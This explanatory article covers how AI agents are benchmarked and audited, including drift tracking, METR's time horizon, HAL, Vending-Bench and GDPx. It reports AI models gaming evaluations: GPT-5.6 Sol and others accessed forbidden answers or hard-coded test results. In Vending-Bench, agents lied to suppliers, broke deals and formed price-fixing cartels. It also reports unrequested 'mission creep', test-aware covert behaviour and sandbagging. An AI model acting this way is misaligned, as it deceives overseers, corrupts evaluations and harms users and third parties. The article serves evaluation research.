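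| Runs | Period at 50 a day | 3-point decline | 10-point decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | One day | 10% | 36% |
| 350 | One week | 27% | 96% |
| 1,400 | Four weeks | 66% | almost 100% |

A tracker of this size would usually detect a 10-point decline within a week. It would probably miss a 3-point decline like the one Anthropic measured for its limit on reply length, especially since Anthropic removed the limit after four days. The table also somewhat overstates the tracker's sensitivity, because running 50 tasks seven times provides less information than running 350 different tasks.

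In the discussion on frontpage, a co-author of SWE-bench recommended using 300 tasks and running them five or ten times a day. He noted that even overloaded servers can change the score. Using more tasks wouldn't reveal every fault. For example, a tracker that runs each task without a break would never have triggered the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning after an idle hour.

Daily testing also produces false alarms. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, a tracker that tests an unchanged product every day for 30 days has a 79 percent chance of reporting at least one significant change. In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown reports that Claude Code's pass rate had fallen to about 52 percent, from a baseline of 65, and calls the decline real because it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Over 95 days, chance alone should produce about five such results.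 He adds that the rate had been slipping for a week, which is better evidence, but he doesn't test whether the full week's decline was significant. Brown also sells a service that lets customers switch between models, so he benefits commercially if people believe that models drift.

### Testing which model answers

A benchmark can miss a change that doesn't affect the score. Another kind of test compares the answers themselves to check whether an endpoint, the address where software sends requests, still serves the expected model.

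Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to an endpoint and to a trusted reference copy of the model, several times each. Answers vary from run to run, so the test compares the two collections as a whole. It measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which they have the same token, and then calculates

distance = similarity within the reference answers + similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups,

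where each term is an average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose two reference answers match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the endpoint. If the endpoint serves the same model, an answer from each group should also match at about 20 positions, and the distance is about zero. If they match at only 14, the distance is 20 + 20 − 28 = 12.

To find out whether chance could produce a distance this large, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the models differ.

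In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, and hidden watermarks in the text. It was much worse at detecting the mildest loss of precision. The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar each, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. With a 5 percent false-alarm rate, chance would account for only one or two. Some endpoints were further from Meta's model than a completely different model would have been.

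Later methods need fewer answers or find smaller differences, but they require more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues from the same year. The test compares only one answer per prompt from the endpoint with about 100 from the reference model, but the tester has to run the reference model and see the probability it gives each token. DiFR's own method also needs the random seed, the number that determines which tokens the model draws. With the same seed, a trusted copy of the model should choose nearly the same tokens, so even a small difference stands out.

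Customers can't check Claude or GPT-6 against the original weights this way, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish them. Customers can still use Gao's test to compare an endpoint with its own past, if they saved enough answers at the time. The test would miss a rare fault, such as the one in August 2025, when Anthropic sent 0.8 percent of some requests to the wrong servers. A sample of 250 answers would have included about two misrouted ones.

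A positive result shows that the answers changed, not that they got worse. When the researchers briefly trained a Llama model on code, the test detected a difference in how the model continued Wikipedia articles. An improved model would also produce a positive result.

### A check that a user can run

The developer with the billing code can test her suspicion without access to the vendor's servers, but she needs to prepare while she is still satisfied with the model.

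1. She chooses about 40 real jobs before seeing how any model does on them. SigNoz's *Are Claude’s Models Actually Getting Better?* gives the reason: anyone who chooses tasks after seeing the scores can end up favouring one result without meaning to. For each job she saves the code as it was, the exact prompt and a short rule for what counts as acceptable.

2. She runs every job once and keeps all the answers, including the bad ones. She also records her verdicts, the model's name, the effort setting and the version of the harness. If she kept only the successes, the test would find a decline where there was none. An unchanged agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would fail about 8 of 40 saved successes on the next run, and it would have no chance to make up for them with gains.

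3. When the agent later seems worse, she first checks her own side. She looks for a changed effort setting, a newly connected tool or conflicting instruction files, and she tries a fresh session in case the old one has become too long.

4. She runs the 40 jobs again from the same starting code, with the same prompts. If the old snapshot is still available, she runs it on the same day with the same settings, so that only the model differs.

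5. A colleague removes names and dates from the old and new answers and shuffles them. The developer judges them all by her written rules. If she accepted 32 of the old answers at the time and accepts only 26 of the same answers now, her standard has probably risen, whatever the new version does.

6. She compares the versions using only her new verdicts, and counts only the jobs on which one version succeeded and the other failed. If the versions are equally good, each of these jobs is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a coin toss. This is the test that Kübler and colleagues recommend. With 10 such jobs, 9 losses would happen by chance about 1 percent of the time, and 8 or more about 5.5 percent.

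7. If the loss looks real, she changes one thing at a time. She can raise the effort, install an older version of the harness, or send the same job directly to the API. In April 2026 this last comparison could have pointed to Claude Code rather than the model.

A user who runs each job several times gets a more reliable result, but she should then combine the runs into one verdict per job, because five failures on the same invoice bug are not five independent pieces of evidence.

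With 40 jobs, she can probably detect only a large decline. If a quarter of the results differ between versions, Kübler's formula gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point decline with about 39 jobs. Detecting a 10-point decline with the same probability takes about 155 jobs, and a 3-point decline about 1,700. An unclear result therefore doesn't show that the agent is as good as before. She can still send the vendor the failed sessions with their dates and version numbers, since Cherny needed only five sessions to find the turns on which Claude had not reasoned at all.

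## How independent evaluators test agents

Independent evaluators are organisations that test models and are separate from the vendor. They use hundreds of tasks and thousands of runs, far more than one developer's 40 jobs, and their staff read what the agents did. But they also have to choose tasks, a harness and a scoring rule, and these choices can change their results as much as they change a launch score.

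### Who tests agents, and who pays

Beth Barnes founded METR, a charity in Berkeley, California, in 2022, according to Wikipedia's *METR*. It measures how difficult a task an agent can complete alone, often before the model's release. METR has also studied a vendor from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI speeds up the company's own research. Apollo Research, which also began as a non-profit, looks for signs that models deceive the people who build or use them. The UK AI Security Institute, a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, tests mainly for dangers, such as a model's ability to help with cyberattacks.

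A group at Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, or HAL. Its members include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who criticised the 2023 GPT-4 study. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists grants from Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes. OpenAI gave the researchers free credits to run its models.

Among commercial evaluators, Artificial Analysis compares models on quality, speed and price, Vals AI tests them on professional work such as law and finance, Irregular tests their hacking skills, and Andon Labs has them run businesses, some simulated and some real. These firms need customers, and a vendor can be both a partner and a test subject. Andon Labs has run experiments with Anthropic, and according to Latent Space's *Reality*, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview had a separate section on Andon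 Labs' tests.

Evaluators test differently depending on their purpose. METR and the UK institute want to know what a model can do at its best, because missing a dangerous ability is worse than overstating it. They look for a harness and a budget that bring out the model's full ability. Someone choosing a coding agent wants to know how it performs at the settings they will use and the price they will pay, which is closer to what HAL and Artificial Analysis measure.

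### One test from start to finish

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether agents can find out why a web shop charges the wrong tax. The task description has to state what counts as done and what the agent may do. In this example, the agent may read and edit the shop's code and run its tests, but it may not change the tests or look up the published fix.

Small differences in the wording of instructions can change an agent's score. AssistantBench, a web research benchmark, includes an instruction not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found that this led some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, to withhold correct answers because they were unsure they had found enough evidence. The harness added an instruction for such cases that conflicted with the benchmark's, so some agents sent an explanation where the scoring program required a blank.

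Next the evaluator builds the environment, usually a virtual machine with a copy of the shop's code, some invented customers and the necessary tools. The evaluator starts every attempt from a fresh copy and keeps the answer key out of the agent's reach. Environments often break. On three benchmarks that the Princeton group examined, agents ran into at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks. Many of those agents might have failed anyway, so the environment probably caused a smaller share of the failures.

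The evaluator then chooses a harness and a budget. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR tries out harnesses on a small set of development tasks and fixes any faults before starting on the larger test set. This keeps it from picking a harness that just happened to score well on the test set. Each run has a limit on tokens and time. An agent that runs out of tokens halfway through a repair gets a zero, as does one that never found the bug, so METR checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

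METR runs every task six times, which reveals a lot about each task but less about the model than one might expect. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. For n tasks with m runs each, the standard error of the average score is

√((B + W/m) / n)

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. If GPT-5 had an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, B would be 1/6 and W would be 1/12. Six runs per task instead of one would then reduce the standard error by only 15 percent, whereas six times as many tasks would reduce it by 59 percent. Most of the luck is in which tasks the evaluator happened to write.

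For the tax bug, a program can score the result by running hidden tests. The score does not show how the agent reached that result, so the evaluator also reads the transcript, the full record of the agent's steps, tool calls and messages. At METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people check each flagged run before anyone changes its score.

The Princeton group used Docent, a tool in which a language model searches transcripts for behaviour that the researchers describe. On AssistantBench, Docent found eight cases in which agents had looked up the benchmark's published answers online. On two other benchmarks, some agents had written plausible-looking results directly into their programs to get past the tests. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how often a flag is right but not how many cases the tool missed.

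Transcripts also show differences between failures that receive the same score. An agent that declines to book a flight and one that books it with the wrong credit card both get zero, but only the second costs the user money. Transcripts can expose faults in the test, too. A harness that came with TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, included real test questions among its worked examples. The Princeton group discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results.

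Finally, the evaluator reports a range as well as a score. METR's roughly 230 tasks come from about 80 families, according to 4o4 AI, a site that summarises AI research. An agent tends to get similar results on related tasks, so a range calculated as if all 230 were unrelated would be too narrow. The process takes METR at least one to two weeks, though the runs could in theory finish in a day. Unless the evaluator had early access, users will have formed an opinion of the model by then.

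### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure is the 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

To find the human times, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and security to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR excludes failed attempts, which could make a hard task look shorter than it is if the slower people give up. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

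METR then fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the human time for a task, the chance of success is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(ln t − ln h)))

where h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic function of the logarithm of t, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from eight to sixteen. The fit looks for the values of h and β that would make the observed successes and failures most likely. At t = h the exponent is zero and the chance is exactly 50 percent.

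If β is 1, the formula shortens to p = 1/(1 + t/h). For an invented agent with a horizon of eight hours, it gives these chances:

| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 30 minutes | 94% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 32 hours | 20% |

An agent with an eight-hour horizon would still fail one in five two-hour tasks. A user who wants it to succeed 99 times in 100 would have to limit it to five-minute tasks. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

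The human times come from people who have never seen the code before. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and someone who works on a project every day would be faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects more harshly that the timings come from a very small and biased sample of people close to METR's researchers. He also argues that the tasks are unrealistic because a program can score all of them, no other agents take part, and mistakes are penalized in only a few. METR has described these limits itself. The objection about timings matters more for the length of the horizons than for comparing models. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the times would halve every horizon but leave the ranking the same.

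A bigger problem by early 2026 was that the tasks had become too easy for the models. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the range was 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. In May METR added a warning that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

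METR published a new version on 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

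The models did worse where the work needed judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### GPT-5.6 Sol at 11, 71 or 270 hours

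In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some runs, the model obtained information about the tests or the expected answer that it was not supposed to see.

METR normally counts runs in which a model cheats as failures. It also calculated results with those runs left out and with them counted as successes. The table compares Sol's results with those of a hypothetical model that attempts ten 32-hour tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on four and fails the other four. With β fixed at 1, the hypothetical model's horizon is 32 × p/(1 − p) hours, where p is its success rate on those tasks.

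| How to count cheating | Invented model's successes | Its horizon | Sol's horizon | 95% range for Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As failure | 2 of 10 | 8 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave the runs out | 2 of 6 | 16 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | 6 of 10 | 48 hours | over 270 hours | — |

The invented model's horizon grows sixfold, although its behaviour is the same in every row. Sol's horizon grew at least 24-fold. When a model appears to solve most of the long tasks, the fitted curve barely drops over the range of task lengths tested. The 50 percent point is then beyond the longest tasks, so METR has to extrapolate.

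METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. The first counts every cheating run as a failure, which probably underestimates Sol because it might have done some of those tasks honestly. Any cheating that METR missed would raise this number, because those runs count as successes. The second excludes the cheating runs. METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the range extends to more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the runs would also overstate the ability of a model that cheats mainly when a task is too hard for it. The third counts the cheating runs as successes, even though Sol did not do the work.

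METR thinks the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the task can also affect how often Sol cheats, so a developer who gives it different instructions may see more or less cheating. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, had the same problem on a smaller scale. It scored 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed, according to Smith in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*, an AI-generated news item.

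METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It had to rely on the long-term trend and on OpenAI's own scores from other benchmarks, which the vendor had shared.

### A year of running a vending machine

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices, negotiating with suppliers and paying daily fees. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the second version adds hostile suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The test has no answer key, and the score is the agent's money at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Each run uses many millions of tokens, so the test shows whether an agent can stick to a sensible plan for much longer than a bug fix takes.

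In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had finished with an average of just over $8,000 and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. An average over five runs can hide a run that failed completely. Four runs that end with $10,000 and one that ends with nothing also average $8,000, but few shop owners would consider that as good as $8,000 every time.

Andon Labs also runs a competitive version in which several agents operate vending machines at the same location and can email each other. In a test published that summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed on a busy San Francisco street. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. This result isn't directly comparable with Opus 4.6's $8,000, because Opus 4.6 had no competitors at its location.

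The transcripts show conduct that the bank balance does not reflect. Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 pretended to go along with price agreements while secretly lowering its prices, broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers. Agreements between competitors to fix prices are illegal in the United States, so an owner who looked only at the bank balance could miss a legal risk.

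The dishonesty may not be why Opus 5 won. Sol also broke promises and earned less. Distill Intelligence, a site that collects news about AI companies, lists another Andon Labs result in which Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most runs and still underperformed. Andon Labs could test whether dishonesty helped Opus 5 by forbidding such deals, enforcing the rule and measuring how much the model's balance falls.

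How much such a transcript should worry a user depends on her set-up. Anthropic's alignment researchers suggest asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model behaves the same way in a test as it would outside one. The billing developer does not let her agent email competitors, so the cartels have little relevance to her. A company whose agent negotiates with suppliers has more reason to worry about the lies.

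### Crossing models with harnesses

Vending-Bench follows a few agents for a long time. HAL ran many agents on shorter tasks to separate the effect of the model from that of the harness. For the 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models with several harnesses on nine benchmarks covering coding, science, web browsing and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000.

Independent evaluators compared two harnesses, BrowserUse and SeeAct, on Online Mind2Web, which tests whether agents can use real websites. Claude models did better in BrowserUse, and OpenAI's did better in SeeAct. A tester who had used only one harness would have reported that one company's models were better in general. Running the whole benchmark cost $171 with GPT-5 in SeeAct and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in BrowserUse, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

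HAL plots accuracy against cost and marks the frontier, the best accuracy available at each cost. Suppose one agent solves 20 percent of tasks at $1 per task and another solves 40 percent at $5. A user who sends half her tasks to each agent solves 30 percent at an average of $3. A third agent that solves 28 percent at $3 is below the frontier, because splitting tasks between the first two solves more for the same cost.

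The most expensive model reached the cost-accuracy frontier on only one of the nine benchmarks, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, reached it on seven. A very cheap agent needs only a few successes to offer the most accuracy per dollar, so this result does not make Flash a strong model. The frontier is more useful for choosing between models such as GPT-5, which scored 30 percent on ScienceAgentBench, and o4-mini, which scored 27 percent at about a fifth of the cost. Because prices change quickly (OpenAI had cut o3's price by 80 percent since its release), HAL records tokens as well as dollars.

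In HAL's tests, more reasoning gave the same accuracy or less in 21 of 36 comparisons. This is evidence that extra reasoning often failed to help, but not that it did harm. If reasoning made no difference, chance would produce a lower score in nearly half of the comparisons and a tie in some others, for a total of about 21. The "high" setting also gave the Claude models only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, so the result may not apply to the maximum effort at which vendors usually test.

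The harness can affect results even when the evaluator has tried to choose a good one. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, the Princeton group had used a harness built for the benchmark. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then told the group about a better one based on Claude Code. Princeton University's *HAL* says that Claude Opus 4.5 "drastically outperforms" its earlier result in the new harness, especially after the group corrected some grading errors by hand. The group declared the benchmark solved. Before the change of harness, an agent that users found excellent in Claude Code had looked mediocre on an independent leaderboard.

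HAL's site now lists 26,597 runs, but the group has paused adding new models. ShellBench, a benchmark from November 2026, tests current models with a similar design. Its researchers built everyday tasks from more than 10 million anonymised interactions with agents, including tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and attempted scams. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in a harness called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56 percent in Pi and 38.1 percent in Claude Code. The choice of model generally mattered more than the harness, though the harness made more difference for stronger models than for weaker ones.

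ShellBench also scores conduct separately from results. Agents failed at least one safety requirement in 15.7 percent of attempts, and in about 10 percent of the attempts that produced the right result. In 79.5 percent of cases, agents did not account for the need to pick up a child from school. Astra had the highest score, yet it completed fewer than half of the tasks in all three identical runs. The researchers did not test the models inside consumer products such as Claude Duet, so their users may have a different experience.

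Evaluators have found other ways to include cost. *The Open Agent Leaderboard*, launched in May 2026, ranks whole agent systems by quality and price. Arena (2026), formerly LMArena, uses nearly 1.8 million real agent sessions. On its August list, Claude Opus 5 at high effort led with a net improvement of 12.19 percent at $1.78 per task, and GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 7.73 percent at $0.74. Using real sessions avoids artificial tasks, but the evaluator doesn't control what people ask for.

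METR's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. Six AI models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress at first, but METR checked carefully and found that the gains were noise.

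### Outside results and vendors' own numbers

Outsiders and vendors rarely test the same model on the same benchmark in the same way. Kapoor and colleagues found only two benchmarks, out of their nine, where anyone had published results for four or more of their models in one harness. When two scores exist, they often differ because of the harness. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the neutral harness and 99.9 percent in the other. A low outside score can also result from the evaluator's mistake, as happened with CORE-Bench.

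An open model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Andon Labs first tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with public weights, through another company's servers. When it repeated the test through Moonshot's own service, the model earned more and became the best open model on Vending-Bench, according to AIgazine. Vending-Bench results vary from run to run, so luck may have contributed. But the Princeton group found that some providers changed a model's weights without notice, and that one service could by default offer versions with different numerical precision under the same name. A vendor's score for an open model may therefore be accurate for its own servers but too high for customers who use the model through another provider.

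Vendor and independent results sometimes disagree because they cover different tests. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of workflow automation, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 percent. Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools, pointed out that Fable 5.1 led by 65.7 to 61.2 on the then-current version of the Artificial Analysis index. These results are compatible because AutomationBench is a single test and the index is an average over many. Independent averages can also disagree with each other, and Epoch AI's index put Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1.

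In one case, a vendor's own figures show much weaker performance than an outside evaluator's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed real research tasks inside the company. In October they succeeded on 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and on 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. If an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and β is 1, METR's formula gives a 93 percent chance of success on a three-hour task. Applied to OpenAI's success rates, the same formula gives a horizon of only about three hours, roughly 12 to 16 times shorter.

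Part of this gap arises because OpenAI and METR count different people's hours. OpenAI's are presumably the hours its own researchers, who know the code, would need, while METR's are the hours newcomers would need. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that specialists may be as much as ten times faster than METR's testers. If they are ten times faster, 40 of METR's hours correspond to about four of OpenAI's and most of the gap disappears, but a smaller difference in speed would leave more of it unexplained.

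Naam argues that messiness accounts for the rest, and he finds a larger gap at higher reliability. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which he puts at 33 and 41 times shorter than he projects from general capability scores. That projection is an extrapolation rather than a METR measurement, and he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for unclear requests and broken tools. Still, agents can fail at short tasks in a real company for reasons that have little to do with length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those for launching one and 25 percent of those for writing code for the systems that serve its models.

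## What outside tests and audits cannot settle

Evaluators often test a model before its release, while the vendor can still act on what they find. But the vendor may change the model after the tests, as may have happened with OpenAI's late changes to GPT-6.2. Testing the released version avoids this problem but comes too late to influence the release.

### Tested versions and released versions

OpenAI lets the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and private evaluators test models before release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that these evaluators could not verify that GPT-5.5 was safe to release, so the public had to take OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI also had no obligation to follow the evaluators' advice.

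Changes to the software around the model can also make a test result out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call this configuration drift in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and they warn that evaluators can mistake a test configuration for the product that customers use.

To learn how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, evaluators need to test a version without those safeguards. Such a test can overstate what the released product will do for ordinary users. For example, the product may refuse a biologist's harmless question that the tested version answered.

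GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, shows how much safeguards can matter. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Tamindir's Turkish news report *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* says agents get up to eight hours per task and run in their own vendor's harness where possible. When the benchmark came out in November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12 percent, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6 percent.

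GPT-6 Astra moves up to first if the ranking leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields in which safety classifiers sometimes block the work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) also suspect that Carbon did best in biology because its classifiers are weaker. A biologist will run into the same blocks, so the results with the safeguards on are more useful to her. The ranking without those three fields is more useful to a chip designer.

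Switching off the classifiers doesn't always remove the refusals. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released later that month, had weaker classifiers than its predecessor, but that the model itself now refused tasks the old classifiers had blocked. Most readers also could not compare Carbon's score with their own experience because, according to Tamindir, only selected cybersecurity teams could use it when GDPx ranked it second.

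### Models that recognise a test

A test result can also mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness, and it matters most in tests of conduct. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that special training had reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent in tests of OpenAI's o3 model. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it suspected a test, and the researchers found evidence that this suspicion itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

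Suppose an agent does work nobody asked for in 1 percent of jobs when it suspects a test and in 10 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80 percent of an evaluator's runs, the evaluator will measure

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 percent.

A user whose jobs never look like tests will get the full 10 percent, more than three times as much.

The effect on an ordinary quality test is probably smaller. A model that notices it is being graded may check its work more carefully, but it won't gain a skill it lacks, such as how to repair a tax calculation. If suspicion raises this agent's success rate from 78 to 80 percent, the evaluator will measure 79.6 percent, 1.6 points more than the user gets. The error could be larger if a model deliberately does badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A vendor that wants a high launch score has no reason to encourage this, but a model might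 do it on a test of dangerous abilities.

Quality also includes how an agent behaves. The billing developer wants an agent that leaves other files alone and reports when a job is unfinished, but an agent could be more careful about both when a task looks like a test. Her own past jobs are useful for checking this behavior because their untidy files and half-explained requests come from real work and look less like a test than an invented company with a hidden answer key.

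### GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment score

GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on GDPx with 19.3 percent, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 16.4 percent. Its biggest gain was in alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. Astra scored 37.6 percent in alignment, and the next best model, Fable 5.2, scored 9.3 percent. Yet thezvi wrote that "mission creep", in which the model takes on more than the user asked for, was common with Astra.

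SemiAnalysis used "alignment" in a narrow sense. In a statement that thezvi quotes, the firm attributed much of Astra's gain in alignment to healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Tamindir reports that the alignment tests also included cybersecurity tasks, and that models broke at least one of a task's rules in 196 of 200 attempts. The alignment score therefore seems to measure mainly whether an agent obeys explicit rules.

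An agent can do well on such a test and still annoy its user. Suppose a clinic asks Astra to move a patient's appointment. Astra respects the patient's privacy by asking before it opens the medical record and sharing nothing with outsiders, but it also rewrites the clinic's reminder letters, which nobody requested. The two claims would conflict only if the benchmark also penalised this kind of unrequested work and Astra had avoided it in testing.

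The score is also low in absolute terms. If it is the share of tasks passed, Astra failed more than 60 percent of them, so even a user who cares only about rules could have many complaints. Safety classifiers can also interfere in some fields, including alignment. If blocked tasks counted as failures, some of Fable 5.2's deficit may come from refusals rather than bad conduct. thezvi also raises the possibility that Astra is very good at doing what an AI grader will rate highly. Reading the transcripts would help show whether Astra asked for permission where a person would have wanted it to.

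The alignment result may account for most of Astra's overall lead. If all 11 fields count equally, Astra's 28.3-point lead in alignment contributes 28.3/11, or 2.6 points, of its 2.9-point overall lead. But Astra also came first when Kan and colleagues left out the three affected fields and gave partial credit, so its lead does not depend on alignment alone.

Kan and colleagues rank Astra first but share the users' complaint, calling OpenAI's new models "extremely unpleasant to work with." They think opinions on social media reflect how pleasant a model is, and that most people who post there don't work on problems hard enough to need its full ability. They have an interest in this argument because they made a very hard benchmark, but some users' habits support it. thezvi quotes several users who have another model give Astra its work and check the results. One refuses to use OpenAI's Codex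 directly but lets Claude call it, which he says works fine.

These users still benefit from the ability that GDPx measures, but they have to pay for a second model and set up the arrangement. Other users may not have work that suits Astra. The article's subtitle calls the model bad at software engineering, so a programmer can get poor results from the model that ranks first overall.

### What an audit can check

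An evaluation measures how a model performs on a set of tasks. An audit checks whether a company's claims are true and whether it follows its own rules. To check a launch score, an evaluator would rerun the benchmark. An auditor with access to the vendor's records could find out how many versions the vendor had tested and whether it published only the best result.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes such audits. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust, and give very rough cost estimates.

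| Level | Time and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, some internal information | Obvious failures of safeguards, dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; samples of logs, internal documents, interviews, some of the model's internals | Sloppy practice, a selection of favourable test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample | $1 million or more |
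| 3, high | Years; full access to all models and the right to examine any decision | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a small scale | Methods of evasion that nobody knows yet | Several million dollars a year |

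At the first level, an auditor might report that it found no evidence, in three weeks of API tests, that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That conclusion covers one system over a short period and relies heavily on what the company told the auditor. At the second level, the auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers receive. This is the lowest level at which an auditor could catch a vendor that had picked its best results.

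When Brundage and colleagues published the paper in January 2026, they considered only level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in 2027 if companies and governments invested soon.

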